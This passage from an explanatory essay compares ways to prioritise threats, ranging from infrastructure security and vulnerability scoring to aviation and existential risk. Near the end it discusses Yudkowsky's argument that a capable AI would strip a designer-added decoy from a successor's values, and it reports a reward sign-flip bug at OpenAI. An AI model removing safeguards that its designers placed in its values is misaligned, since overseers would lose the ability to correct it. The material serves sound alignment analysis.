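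Suppose the danger were instead a single fire, equally likely to start in either building, and the protection were sprinklers. The defender should then put all 0.8 on the larger building. The average loss would be 40 (half of 20 plus half of 60), compared with 45 for the division that works best against the attacker. The best design for the same buildings and budget therefore depends on whether the threat can choose its target.

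Past attacks can badly mislead the defender here. While neither building has any protection, attackers will always choose the larger one. A defender who assumed this would continue would put all the protection there and expect to lose 20, but would actually lose 60.

Severity alone gives the right answer when the budget is small. Until the larger building has protection of 0.4, an attack on it causes a loss of more than 60, so all the protection should go there. After that, the defender should start dividing it between the buildings. An organisation with very little to spend can reasonably begin with its most valuable target, but it should expect to change its priorities as its defences improve.

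The equal division also limits the expected loss to 45 whichever building the attacker prefers, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's motives. The defender does need good estimates of the damage and of how well the protection works. The division can't determine how much to spend in total, because that depends on how likely an attack is.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

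Security officials often use a simpler method. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor*, the US Department of Homeland Security divides the risk of terrorism into threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Several methods multiply the three to decide which American infrastructure to protect.

Cox, who also criticized the risk matrix, argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that scores from this formula can be a poor guide to where to spend money. One reason is that the three numbers may depend on each other. In an invented example, a stadium and an office each have a 10% chance of an attack in a given year, and any attack succeeds. An attack on the office would cause a loss of 70 at any time. An attack on the stadium would cause a loss of 100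 when it is full and nothing when it is empty, and it is full half the time, so the average loss is 50. The formula gives 7 for the office and 5 for the stadium. But attackers will wait until the stadium is full, so its expected loss is actually 10, and it should rank above the office.

A deeper problem is that the threat figure depends on what the defender does. In the game, the chance that the attacker will choose the smaller building is zero before the defender protects the larger one and 100% once all the protection is there. No single number for "threat" can be right in both cases. Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox and colleagues as calling these models a practical approach. The two-building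 game is a very small model of this type.

Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who has defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would scale to a real terrorism assessment. This is a fair objection to the alternatives, because a country has thousands of possible targets and a two-level model requires estimates of how attackers see each one. It is a weaker defence of the formula, since one small example is enough to show that multiplying the three numbers can reverse a ranking. The formula is probably safe enough for describing a single site under its present defences. But before using it to decide what protection to buy, an official should ask which targets the attackers would turn to instead.

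### The attacker American nuclear plants must withstand

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker that a plant must be ready for on any day, and mostly avoid estimating how often attacks will happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations have included these descriptions, called design basis threats, since 1979.

The public text of the current rule, 10 CFR 73.1, is in *Purpose and scope* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule requires plants to prepare for attackers who are well trained, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment they need to reach. They may arrive in one group or several, through one entrance or many, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. Someone inside may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. Plants must also prepare for an internal threat, bombs in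 land vehicles and boats, and a cyber attack.

The public text gives neither the number of attackers nor the size of the bombs. The NRC sends those details to plant owners in confidence, because they could help someone plan an attack.

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the NRC set the details after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC's threat assessment staff studied intelligence about terrorists worldwide. For each weapon or tactic, they asked who had used it, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. They had very little information about nuclear plants in particular. They set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells, reasoning that the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group. The commissioners who head the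 NRC then voted on the staff's proposals.

Past frequency therefore came back into the process indirectly. The staff recommended against including an attack by air, for example, because terrorists had seldom used one to get into a fixed site. But those attackers had other methods available, and attackers may choose differently once plants are much harder to attack on the ground.

Severity had a more direct influence. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons sites, sets its own design basis threats and requires a stronger defence where attackers could steal or detonate a weapon than where they could only release radiation, because it considers the consequences "orders of magnitude" greater. The NRC likewise sets stricter requirements for facilities holding material usable in a weapon. However, the Department of Energy's list of weapons attackers might use was longer than the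 NRC's for sites where the danger was a release of radiation.

### Did the threat reflect the attackers or the guards?

GAO found the NRC's process generally logical, and the April 2003 revision increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb. But the auditors were troubled by how some items had been removed from the draft.

In January 2003 the threat staff sent the draft to the nuclear industry and others for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected to the proposed vehicle bomb, partly because some sites lacked the land to keep a vehicle far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the association had suggested and removed several weapons to which it had objected. According to the association, defending against one of the proposed weapons would have cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially, and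 then up to $2 million a year.

The commissioners removed two more weapons, although the staff had strong intelligence to support including them. One had been found in hidden caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

GAO concluded that the process created the appearance that the NRC had based changes on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, head of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called the report shocking and accused the industry of "inappropriate influence".

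NRC officials answered that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences it was reasonable to require, not from industry objections alone. The commissioners also argued that a private guard force cannot reasonably defend against every threat. A 1967 rule, written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind, exempts plants from having to defend against an "enemy of the United States".

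The NRC was right that a private company can't be responsible for stopping an army, and a design basis needs an upper limit. But how strong attackers are and how much of that strength the guards should face are separate questions, and the NRC let the same staff work on both at once. If staff adjust their answer to the first question to suit the second, nobody can see which attacks remain uncovered or who else should deal with them. GAO recommended separating the two tasks and giving the commissioners explicit criteria for what is reasonable. The NRC resisted detailed criteria, which officials said would reduce the commissioners' discretion. However, GAO later reported that the threat staff would finish an initial assessment before anyone asked the industry for its views.

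By then, Congress's Energy Policy Act of 2005 had required the NRC to consider 12 factors in revising the threat, including large explosive devices and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

### Listing and scoring threats to software

Software designers face many more kinds of attack than a guard force does, and most of their attackers can easily try again. Threat modelling means working out, before or during development, what an attacker might do. The designers draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, mark where it passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and look for possible attacks at each of those points.

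Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, proposed a checklist for this in 1999. Its name, STRIDE, comes from the initials of six types of threat, which apply to the encrypted archive as follows:

| Type | Example in the archive |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder logs in as a member of staff |
| Tampering | Someone alters a stored record |
| Repudiation | A member of staff deletes a file and can deny it, because there is no log |
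| Information disclosure | An intruder copies files, perhaps to decrypt them years later |
| Denial of service | An attacker overloads the archive so that nobody can use it |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers |

STRIDE helps designers notice threats they might otherwise forget, but it doesn't rank them. For that, Microsoft used a scoring system called DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, a team scored each threat from 1 to 10 on all five and averaged the scores.

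DREAD has much the same weaknesses as the risk priority numbers that manufacturers use. Suppose a flaw could expose every record in the archive, but attackers would find it hard to discover and use. It might score 10, 10, 2, 10 and 1, an average of 6.6. A flaw that lets anyone deface the login page might score 3, 10, 9, 3 and 9, an average of 6.8, and would therefore rank higher. The discoverability score is especially doubtful, because one attacker can find a flaw and tell thousands of others, and many teams gave every flaw a 10 for it.

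Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by 2008, because different people gave the same threat different scores and then argued about them. It moved to a "bug bar", a table that fixes the severity of each kind of flaw in advance. For instance, a flaw that lets an anonymous user run programs on a server over the internet is critical, whoever assesses it. The bug bar produces more consistent decisions than DREAD, but it is little help in predicting which of two critical flaws attackers will use.

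### Severity scores and predicted attacks

Organisations that run software have to decide which known flaws to fix first. Each publicly listed flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, and most also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an exploit could do. A score of 7 or more is high, and 9 or more is critical. For years many organisations used the score to set their priorities, although it includes no estimate of how likely an attack is.

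Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested that practice in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). They compared flaws that attackers had used in the real world with similar flaws that attackers had left alone, and looked at which warning signs separated the two groups. Doctors had used the same method to link smoking with lung cancer. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published demonstration of the attack was a significantly better warning sign, and the sale of an attack tool on the black market was better still.

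The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, based on data about the flaw, published attack code and recent attacks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association that maintains both systems, compared them on about 139,000 flaws as of October 2023. Attackers used about 3,850 of these flaws in the following 30 days.

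| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those fixed that attackers used | Share of attacked flaws that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |

The EPSS rule needed about a twentieth of the work but missed more than a third of the flaws that attackers used, so an organisation with the staff to fix every flaw with a CVSS score above 7 would have been safer doing that. CVSS did better here than Allodi and Massacci's result would suggest, since fixing 57.4% of flaws at random would have caught only about the same share of the attacked ones. These figures come from the third version of EPSS, which FIRST replaced with a fourth in March 2025.

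EPSS forecasts how likely a flaw is to be attacked, which CVSS does not, but it doesn't estimate damage. A flaw with a 2% chance of being attacked may deserve attention before one with a 40% chance if the first is in the software that guards the archive's keys and the second is on a page of staff lunch menus. The forecast also applies to attackers in general, and somebody who wants this particular archive may use a flaw that others ignore. If every organisation fixed only the flaws with high forecasts, attackers would have good reason to turn to the others, as in the game with two buildings.

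### A hundred thousand flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Its catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks had gained 1,363 entries during 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number published.

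VulnCheck calculates this figure by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be under attack by the number newly published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Some of the flaws under attack are years old, so the figure is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) gives a true share for the previous year, finding that attackers had used 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year.

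Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks on software, avoids dividing the number of flaws attacked by the number published. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, so the number of published flaws can rise even if attackers exploit no more of them. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that software is getting safer.

A steady ratio isn't very reassuring either, because 1.4% of a much larger number is more attacks. Garrity counted 495 newly attacked flaws in the first half of 2026. If the November total uses the same basis, VulnCheck added another 868 in the next four and a half months. Other measures of the trend differ. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of attacked flaws rose 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).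 Google put the growth in attacks at almost 100% (reported in Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

These sources all fit the view that attackers use only a small minority of flaws, which makes severity a poor way to organise the work. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) notes that Microsoft averaged about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, but its October release had 1,415. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers were known to have used one of the 1,415.

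The US government has changed its rules accordingly. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and put off the rest. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They consider whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be fully automated, and whether it gives partial or total control. Severity still counts through the last factor, alongside signs that an attack is likely. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw.

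Waiting for proof of an attack carries its own risk. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a system for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how attackers were using five of them within 24 hours on decoy servers the company had set up. Nearly four weeks later, CISA's list of attacked flaws still included none from OpenEMR. A clinic with its records system open to the internet would have had to act based only on its exposure and the likely damage.

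### The locked cockpit door

A defence against one attacker can also give another attacker an opportunity. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that people in the cabin could not force open. In case the pilots collapsed, a crew member outside the cockpit of an Airbus A320 could enter an emergency code, which would unlock the door after a short delay. A pilot could prevent this by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for several minutes. The switch was necessary because hijackers might force a flight attendant to give them the code.

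On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. According to the March 2016 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the door buzzer, knocking, voices asking him to open the door and finally violent blows. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

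The BEA concluded that the co-pilot planned and deliberately carried out the crash while suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. He chose a time for the crash when the cockpit door would keep others out, and the BEA found that the door's resistance to force made it impossible for anyone to get in before the impact.

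A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and flew into the ground in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard. The two crashes, sixteen months apart, show that the number of past hijackings was an incomplete basis for the design, because the stronger door also changed what a suicidal pilot could do. They don't prove that strengthening the doors was a mistake, since nobody can count the hijackings the doors have prevented.

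No setting of the lock deals with both threats, because a door that can always be opened from outside lets hijackers in, and one that can always be kept shut from inside lets a pilot who means to crash lock everyone else out. The BEA recommended no changes to the door and focused on pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how to reduce the financial loss that discourages pilots from reporting an illness. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency had recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed that advice in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. One of those risks is that the two-person rule gives another person access to the cockpit.

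## Rare catastrophes and the case for putting the worst harm first

Hijackings and deliberate crashes are so rare that a single one can double a decade's losses. Earthquakes, wars and pandemics follow a similar pattern. For harms like these, ranking by expected loss can give nearly the same order as ranking by severity, because a few of the worst events may account for much of the total loss.

### When a few events cause most of the loss

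Analysts often describe such losses with a power law, or Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss exceeds some size $x$ is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}$$

where $m$ is the smallest loss that counts and the exponent $a$ determines how quickly large losses become rare. If $a$ is 3, losses ten times as large are 1,000 times as rare. If $a$ is 1.2, they are only about 16 times as rare, and statisticians say that the distribution has a heavy tail.

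As long as $a$ is above 1, the worst fraction $p$ of events causes this share of all loss:

$$p^{\,1 - 1/a}$$

A loss is among the worst fraction $p$ if it exceeds $m\,p^{-1/a}$. Losses above any threshold average $a/(a-1)$ times that threshold, so the worst ones contribute $p \times \frac{a}{a-1} \times m\,p^{-1/a}$ to the average loss per event. The average over all events is $\frac{a}{a-1} \times m$. Dividing the contribution by this average gives the worst losses' share of the total, $p^{1-1/a}$.

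| Exponent $a$ | Share of all loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 5% |

A designer can concentrate on ordinary events and still deal with nearly all of the loss if the exponent is 3, but at 1.2, a defence that fails in the worst 1% of events does not prevent almost half of the loss.

Records are a poor guide to which case applies. A log of 50 events has about a 60% chance of containing none from the worst 1%. If the exponent is 1.2, the average loss in such a log will typically be little more than half the true average. If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the recorded average tends to rise as the log gets longer. Real losses have a limit, since deaths can't exceed the population, but that limit may be too far above any recorded loss to help.

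### Limits that tighten as accidents grow

Some regulators set a limit for each size of accident instead of relying on one average. They plot the frequency $F$ of accidents that kill at least $N$ people, which is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage, and require the curve to stay below a line:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that whoever draws the line has to choose the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death ($C$), the slope ($\alpha$) and any cut-offs. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if the slope is 1, and a hundred times as rare if it is 2. Farmer's 1967 line for radioactive releases had a slope of 1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 30 times as rare.

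British and Dutch criteria differ in how sharply the tolerable frequency of an accident falls as the number of deaths rises. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive judged an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend that point into a line with a slope of 1, which means that a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the tolerable frequency by a factor of 10. The Dutch guideline for plants that handle dangerous substances has a slope of 2, which lowers it by a factor of 100.

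| Deaths | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

On the British line, the number of deaths multiplied by the allowed yearly frequency is 0.01 deaths a year for accidents of every size, so each death counts equally. On the Dutch line, the product falls from 0.0001 for ten deaths to 0.000001 for a thousand. The Dutch limit in effect gives each death in a thousand-death accident a hundred times the weight of one in a ten-death accident. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a safety consultancy's guide, describes the Dutch limit as so restrictive that its merits are questionable, and reports that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100.

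Most people seem to dislike large accidents more than the expected number of deaths implies. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 1 million chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected toll, but Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* notes that people usually find the second less acceptable, partly because it makes the news. News coverage is a weak reason to spend more on preventing large accidents. A better reason is that they can do extra harm by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a town, although an analyst could include that harm directly in the severity.

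Limit lines can also produce inconsistent decisions. The statistician Andrew Evans has pursued this problem for years, and Evans and Høj (2023) return to it in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. In an invented example using the British line, Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens once in 9,000 years. It breaks the limit of once in 10,000 years, with an expected toll of 0.011 deaths a year. Plant B has accidents that kill 1, 10 and 100 people, each as frequent as the line allows. Its expected toll is higher, at 0.028 deaths a year, but it passes because the line limits each accident size separately rather than the total toll.

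### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the preference for preventing the largest harms much further. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect, including people not yet born), severity (how badly they affect each one) and probability. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, are extreme in both scope and severity.

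Bostrom's argument rests on the number of people who might live in future. He took $10^{16}$ lives as a conservative figure for an Earth that stays habitable. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save an expected

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred million. Few other projects could compete with that, so he proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A designer who followed it would always make the existential threat primary, however unlikely it was, provided that some available design could reduce it.

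One objection to maxipok accepts that the far future matters most. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical case in which governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If surviving without the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours forming it, because an authoritarian civilisation that survives counts as OK. The rule works only if almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. The article gives good reasons to doubt this, including that a permanent dictator could produce a future of almost any value.

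David Thorstad, another philosopher, questions the figure of a hundred million lives. According to Harris's summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that severe risks make the future less valuable to protect. Suppose extinction has a 20% chance of happening in every century. Civilisation then lasts about five centuries on average, and removing this century's risk saves 20% of five centuries, which is one century. If the risk is 1% a century, removing it saves 1% of a hundred centuries, which is also one century. Bostrom's enormous figure therefore depends on the risk becoming very small later. That may happen if the present dangers come from a few technologies that people learn to control, but that forecast needs its own evidence.

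### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about catastrophes without counting future lives. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change might have made the world far poorer.

An extra unit of consumption matters more to poorer people. In the standard formula, it is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption relative to today's and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, the unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth of today's consumption as to people living at today's level. If we write consumption as $C = e^{y}$, the value becomes $e^{-\eta y}$, which grows exponentially as $y$ falls towards a collapse in consumption.

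The answer then depends on how fast the probability of a collapse shrinks as the collapse gets larger. If $y$ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known spread, the probability shrinks faster than the value of a unit grows, and the average is finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of $y$. The value of a unit grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces that shrinkage, so the average is infinite. With more data, this happens only at more extreme values of $y$, but the average is still infinite.

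To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, the level at which civilisation in effect ends. He tied it to how highly people value survival. If $\eta$ is 2 and people value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" is that the amount worth giving up today grows without limit as the value of survival rises. The result of a cost-benefit analysis may therefore depend mainly on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows how to set.

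Figures from *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) make the effect of the tail easier to see. Weitzman fitted two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to the same two points, 3°C and 4.5°C.

| Warming above | Chance with a heavy (Pareto) tail | Chance with a thin (normal) tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
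| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | About 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | About 1 in 3 billion |

Two experts could agree on the likely outcomes and still differ by a factor of 20,000 on the probability of 10°C of warming. They might also disagree about the damage. A widely used economic model, extended to temperatures its makers never meant it for, implies that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. That is roughly what the world would lose by growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2% for two centuries.

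### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built that model, accepted that rare events can be very important but thought the theorem needed implausible assumptions. In a 2010 discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he imagined that the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula without a floor, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, because zero consumption counts as infinitely bad. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive.

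Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail had an exponent of about 4.2, and the average of $C^{-\eta}$ is finite if the exponent is greater than $\eta$, so $\eta = 2$ seems safe. For the worst disasters, with falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.4, give or take 0.75, which leaves a smaller margin. His draft adds 1 to the exponent before making the comparison, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The data also cover single countries, which can get help from abroad after a disaster, as a ruined planet could not.

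His more useful contribution was a test that designers can run. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Analysts repeat the calculation for the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. If the distance levels off, extreme earthquakes matter, but the code can still specify a distance. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, no cut-off is safe and the extreme events determine the design.

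He also pointed out that the theorem does not imply any particular policy. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, their severity gives no reason to prefer one defence to another, however much they add to the expected loss. Designers choosing a primary threat are likewise comparing designs, so a harm that is equally likely under all of them does not affect the choice.

Weitzman had already answered part of this. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity with a cap on damage or a different formula, but the result is then a large number that depends on where they put the cap. That seems right, and it makes the theorem a good reason to distrust a precise answer but not to spend without limit. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

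### When the estimate is less reliable than the risk

Some catastrophes are given reassuringly low probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a particle collider would cause a disaster. Like failure rates for aircraft software, such figures cannot be tested, so they are only as reliable as the argument behind them.

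Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for a mistake in that argument. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is

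$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The chance of catastrophe is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The same possibility would barely change the estimate for an ordinary risk, such as one that a report had put at 10%.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, though calculating a dose is far simpler than analyzing a risk. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese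 fisherman.

Colliders provide a closer case. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, a safety analysis put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and stars under natural cosmic rays, and had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing. The machine had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap that the experts had missed. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap did no harm, because when they repaired the argument they got a lower figure, below one in a trillion a year.

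Because a safety argument may be wrong, it helps to have a second one that doesn't depend on the first. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gave three reasons not to worry about black holes: they should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and if they could lose it, black holes would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But three arguments from the same branch of physics may share a mistake, just as backup parts can share a weakness.

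The formula also applies to the archive, whose designers assumed no chance of broken encryption for ten years. Let $q$ be the chance that this forecast is wrong and that the 5% annual risk starts at once. The expected loss in the first year is then

$$q \times 0.05 \times 5{,}000 = 250q$$

This reaches 20, the figure for break-ins, when $q$ is 8%. The designers can still rank break-ins first if they are at least 92% sure of their forecast, which is far easier to defend than a probability of zero.

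### Prevention, response and resilience

Taking extreme harm seriously still leaves the question of what to build. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

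$$p = c \times g \times e$$

where $c$ is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, $g$ the chance that it then gets past response, and $e$ the chance that it finally gets past resilience.

With invented values of 20%, 10% and 5%, $p$ is 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three values halves $p$, so the best layer to strengthen is the one whose value designers can halve with the fewest resources. Comparing percentage points would mislead them, because a two-point cut reduces the risk by a tenth for prevention (20% to 18%) but by two-fifths for resilience (5% to 3%).

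Some layers are hardly worth strengthening. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, the damage is global almost immediately, so $g$ is close to 1 and money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids and to securing food. An epidemic grows gradually, which leaves much more time to respond. Where every layer has some chance of working, the first improvements to each are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should cover all three. With a small budget, it may make sense to fund only the first layer.

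Resilience also helps when designers cannot list the threats. Stored food is useful after an asteroid strike, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, much as spare power equipment helps a reactor regardless of what cut off its power. Resilience is less dependable against someone trying to kill everybody, because that person can look for the survivors' shelters.

The layers can also weaken each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow an epidemic but also slow research on a treatment. The formula accounts for this only if the designers re-estimate $g$ and $e$ after each change rather than reusing the old values.

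### Keeping likely errors away from the worst outcomes

A different approach is to accept that a system may fail and design it so that its failures are less terrible. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this to a hypothetical AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky calls an outcome worse than extinction, such as endless suffering, a hyperexistential risk. He argues that designers should keep the AI far from any design that would cause such an outcome.

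Suppose designers wrote down everything people value as a function $V$ and built an AI to maximise it. A single sign error would make the AI maximise $-V$, so it would seek out whatever people find most horrible. A more limited AI with no information about such horrors could still kill everyone after the same error, but it would have no description of anything worse to aim at. An extortionist could also use $V$ to work out which threat would be most effective against an AI that gives in to threats.

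A small version of this error happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model to write text people would rate highly. Human raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low scores to steer the model away from it. The bug turned those scores into high rewards, so the model learned to produce such text in fluent English. The training ran overnight while the researchers slept.

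One possible fix is for the designers to add a decoy to the AI's values, a meaningless event such as a certain string of characters on a piece of paper, and mark it as the worst thing possible. A reversed AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. Yudkowsky expects this to fail, because a capable AI would see that the event is dangerous only because its own values mention it, and would delete the decoy from any successor it built. He prefers an early AI that does limited tasks, avoids all side effects its operators have not approved, and never learns to distinguish death from fates worse than death, because people labelling examples for it would mark both as "bad".

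Designers can reduce severity this way without estimating how often signs flip. It works because fates worse than death are a narrow target. Yudkowsky doesn't think they can keep an AI equally far from ordinary catastrophe, since any system powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it.

Readers of the article raised two good objections. The first is that an AI that cannot tell death from something worse will be indifferent if it has to choose between them, and would not help a dying patient who begs for an end to pain. The second is that it is hard to see how an AI could learn what people like without learning what they dislike, because a preference is a comparison. The principle therefore suits a system with a narrow job better than one that has to weigh people's interests generally.

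### Tiny probabilities and unlimited budgets

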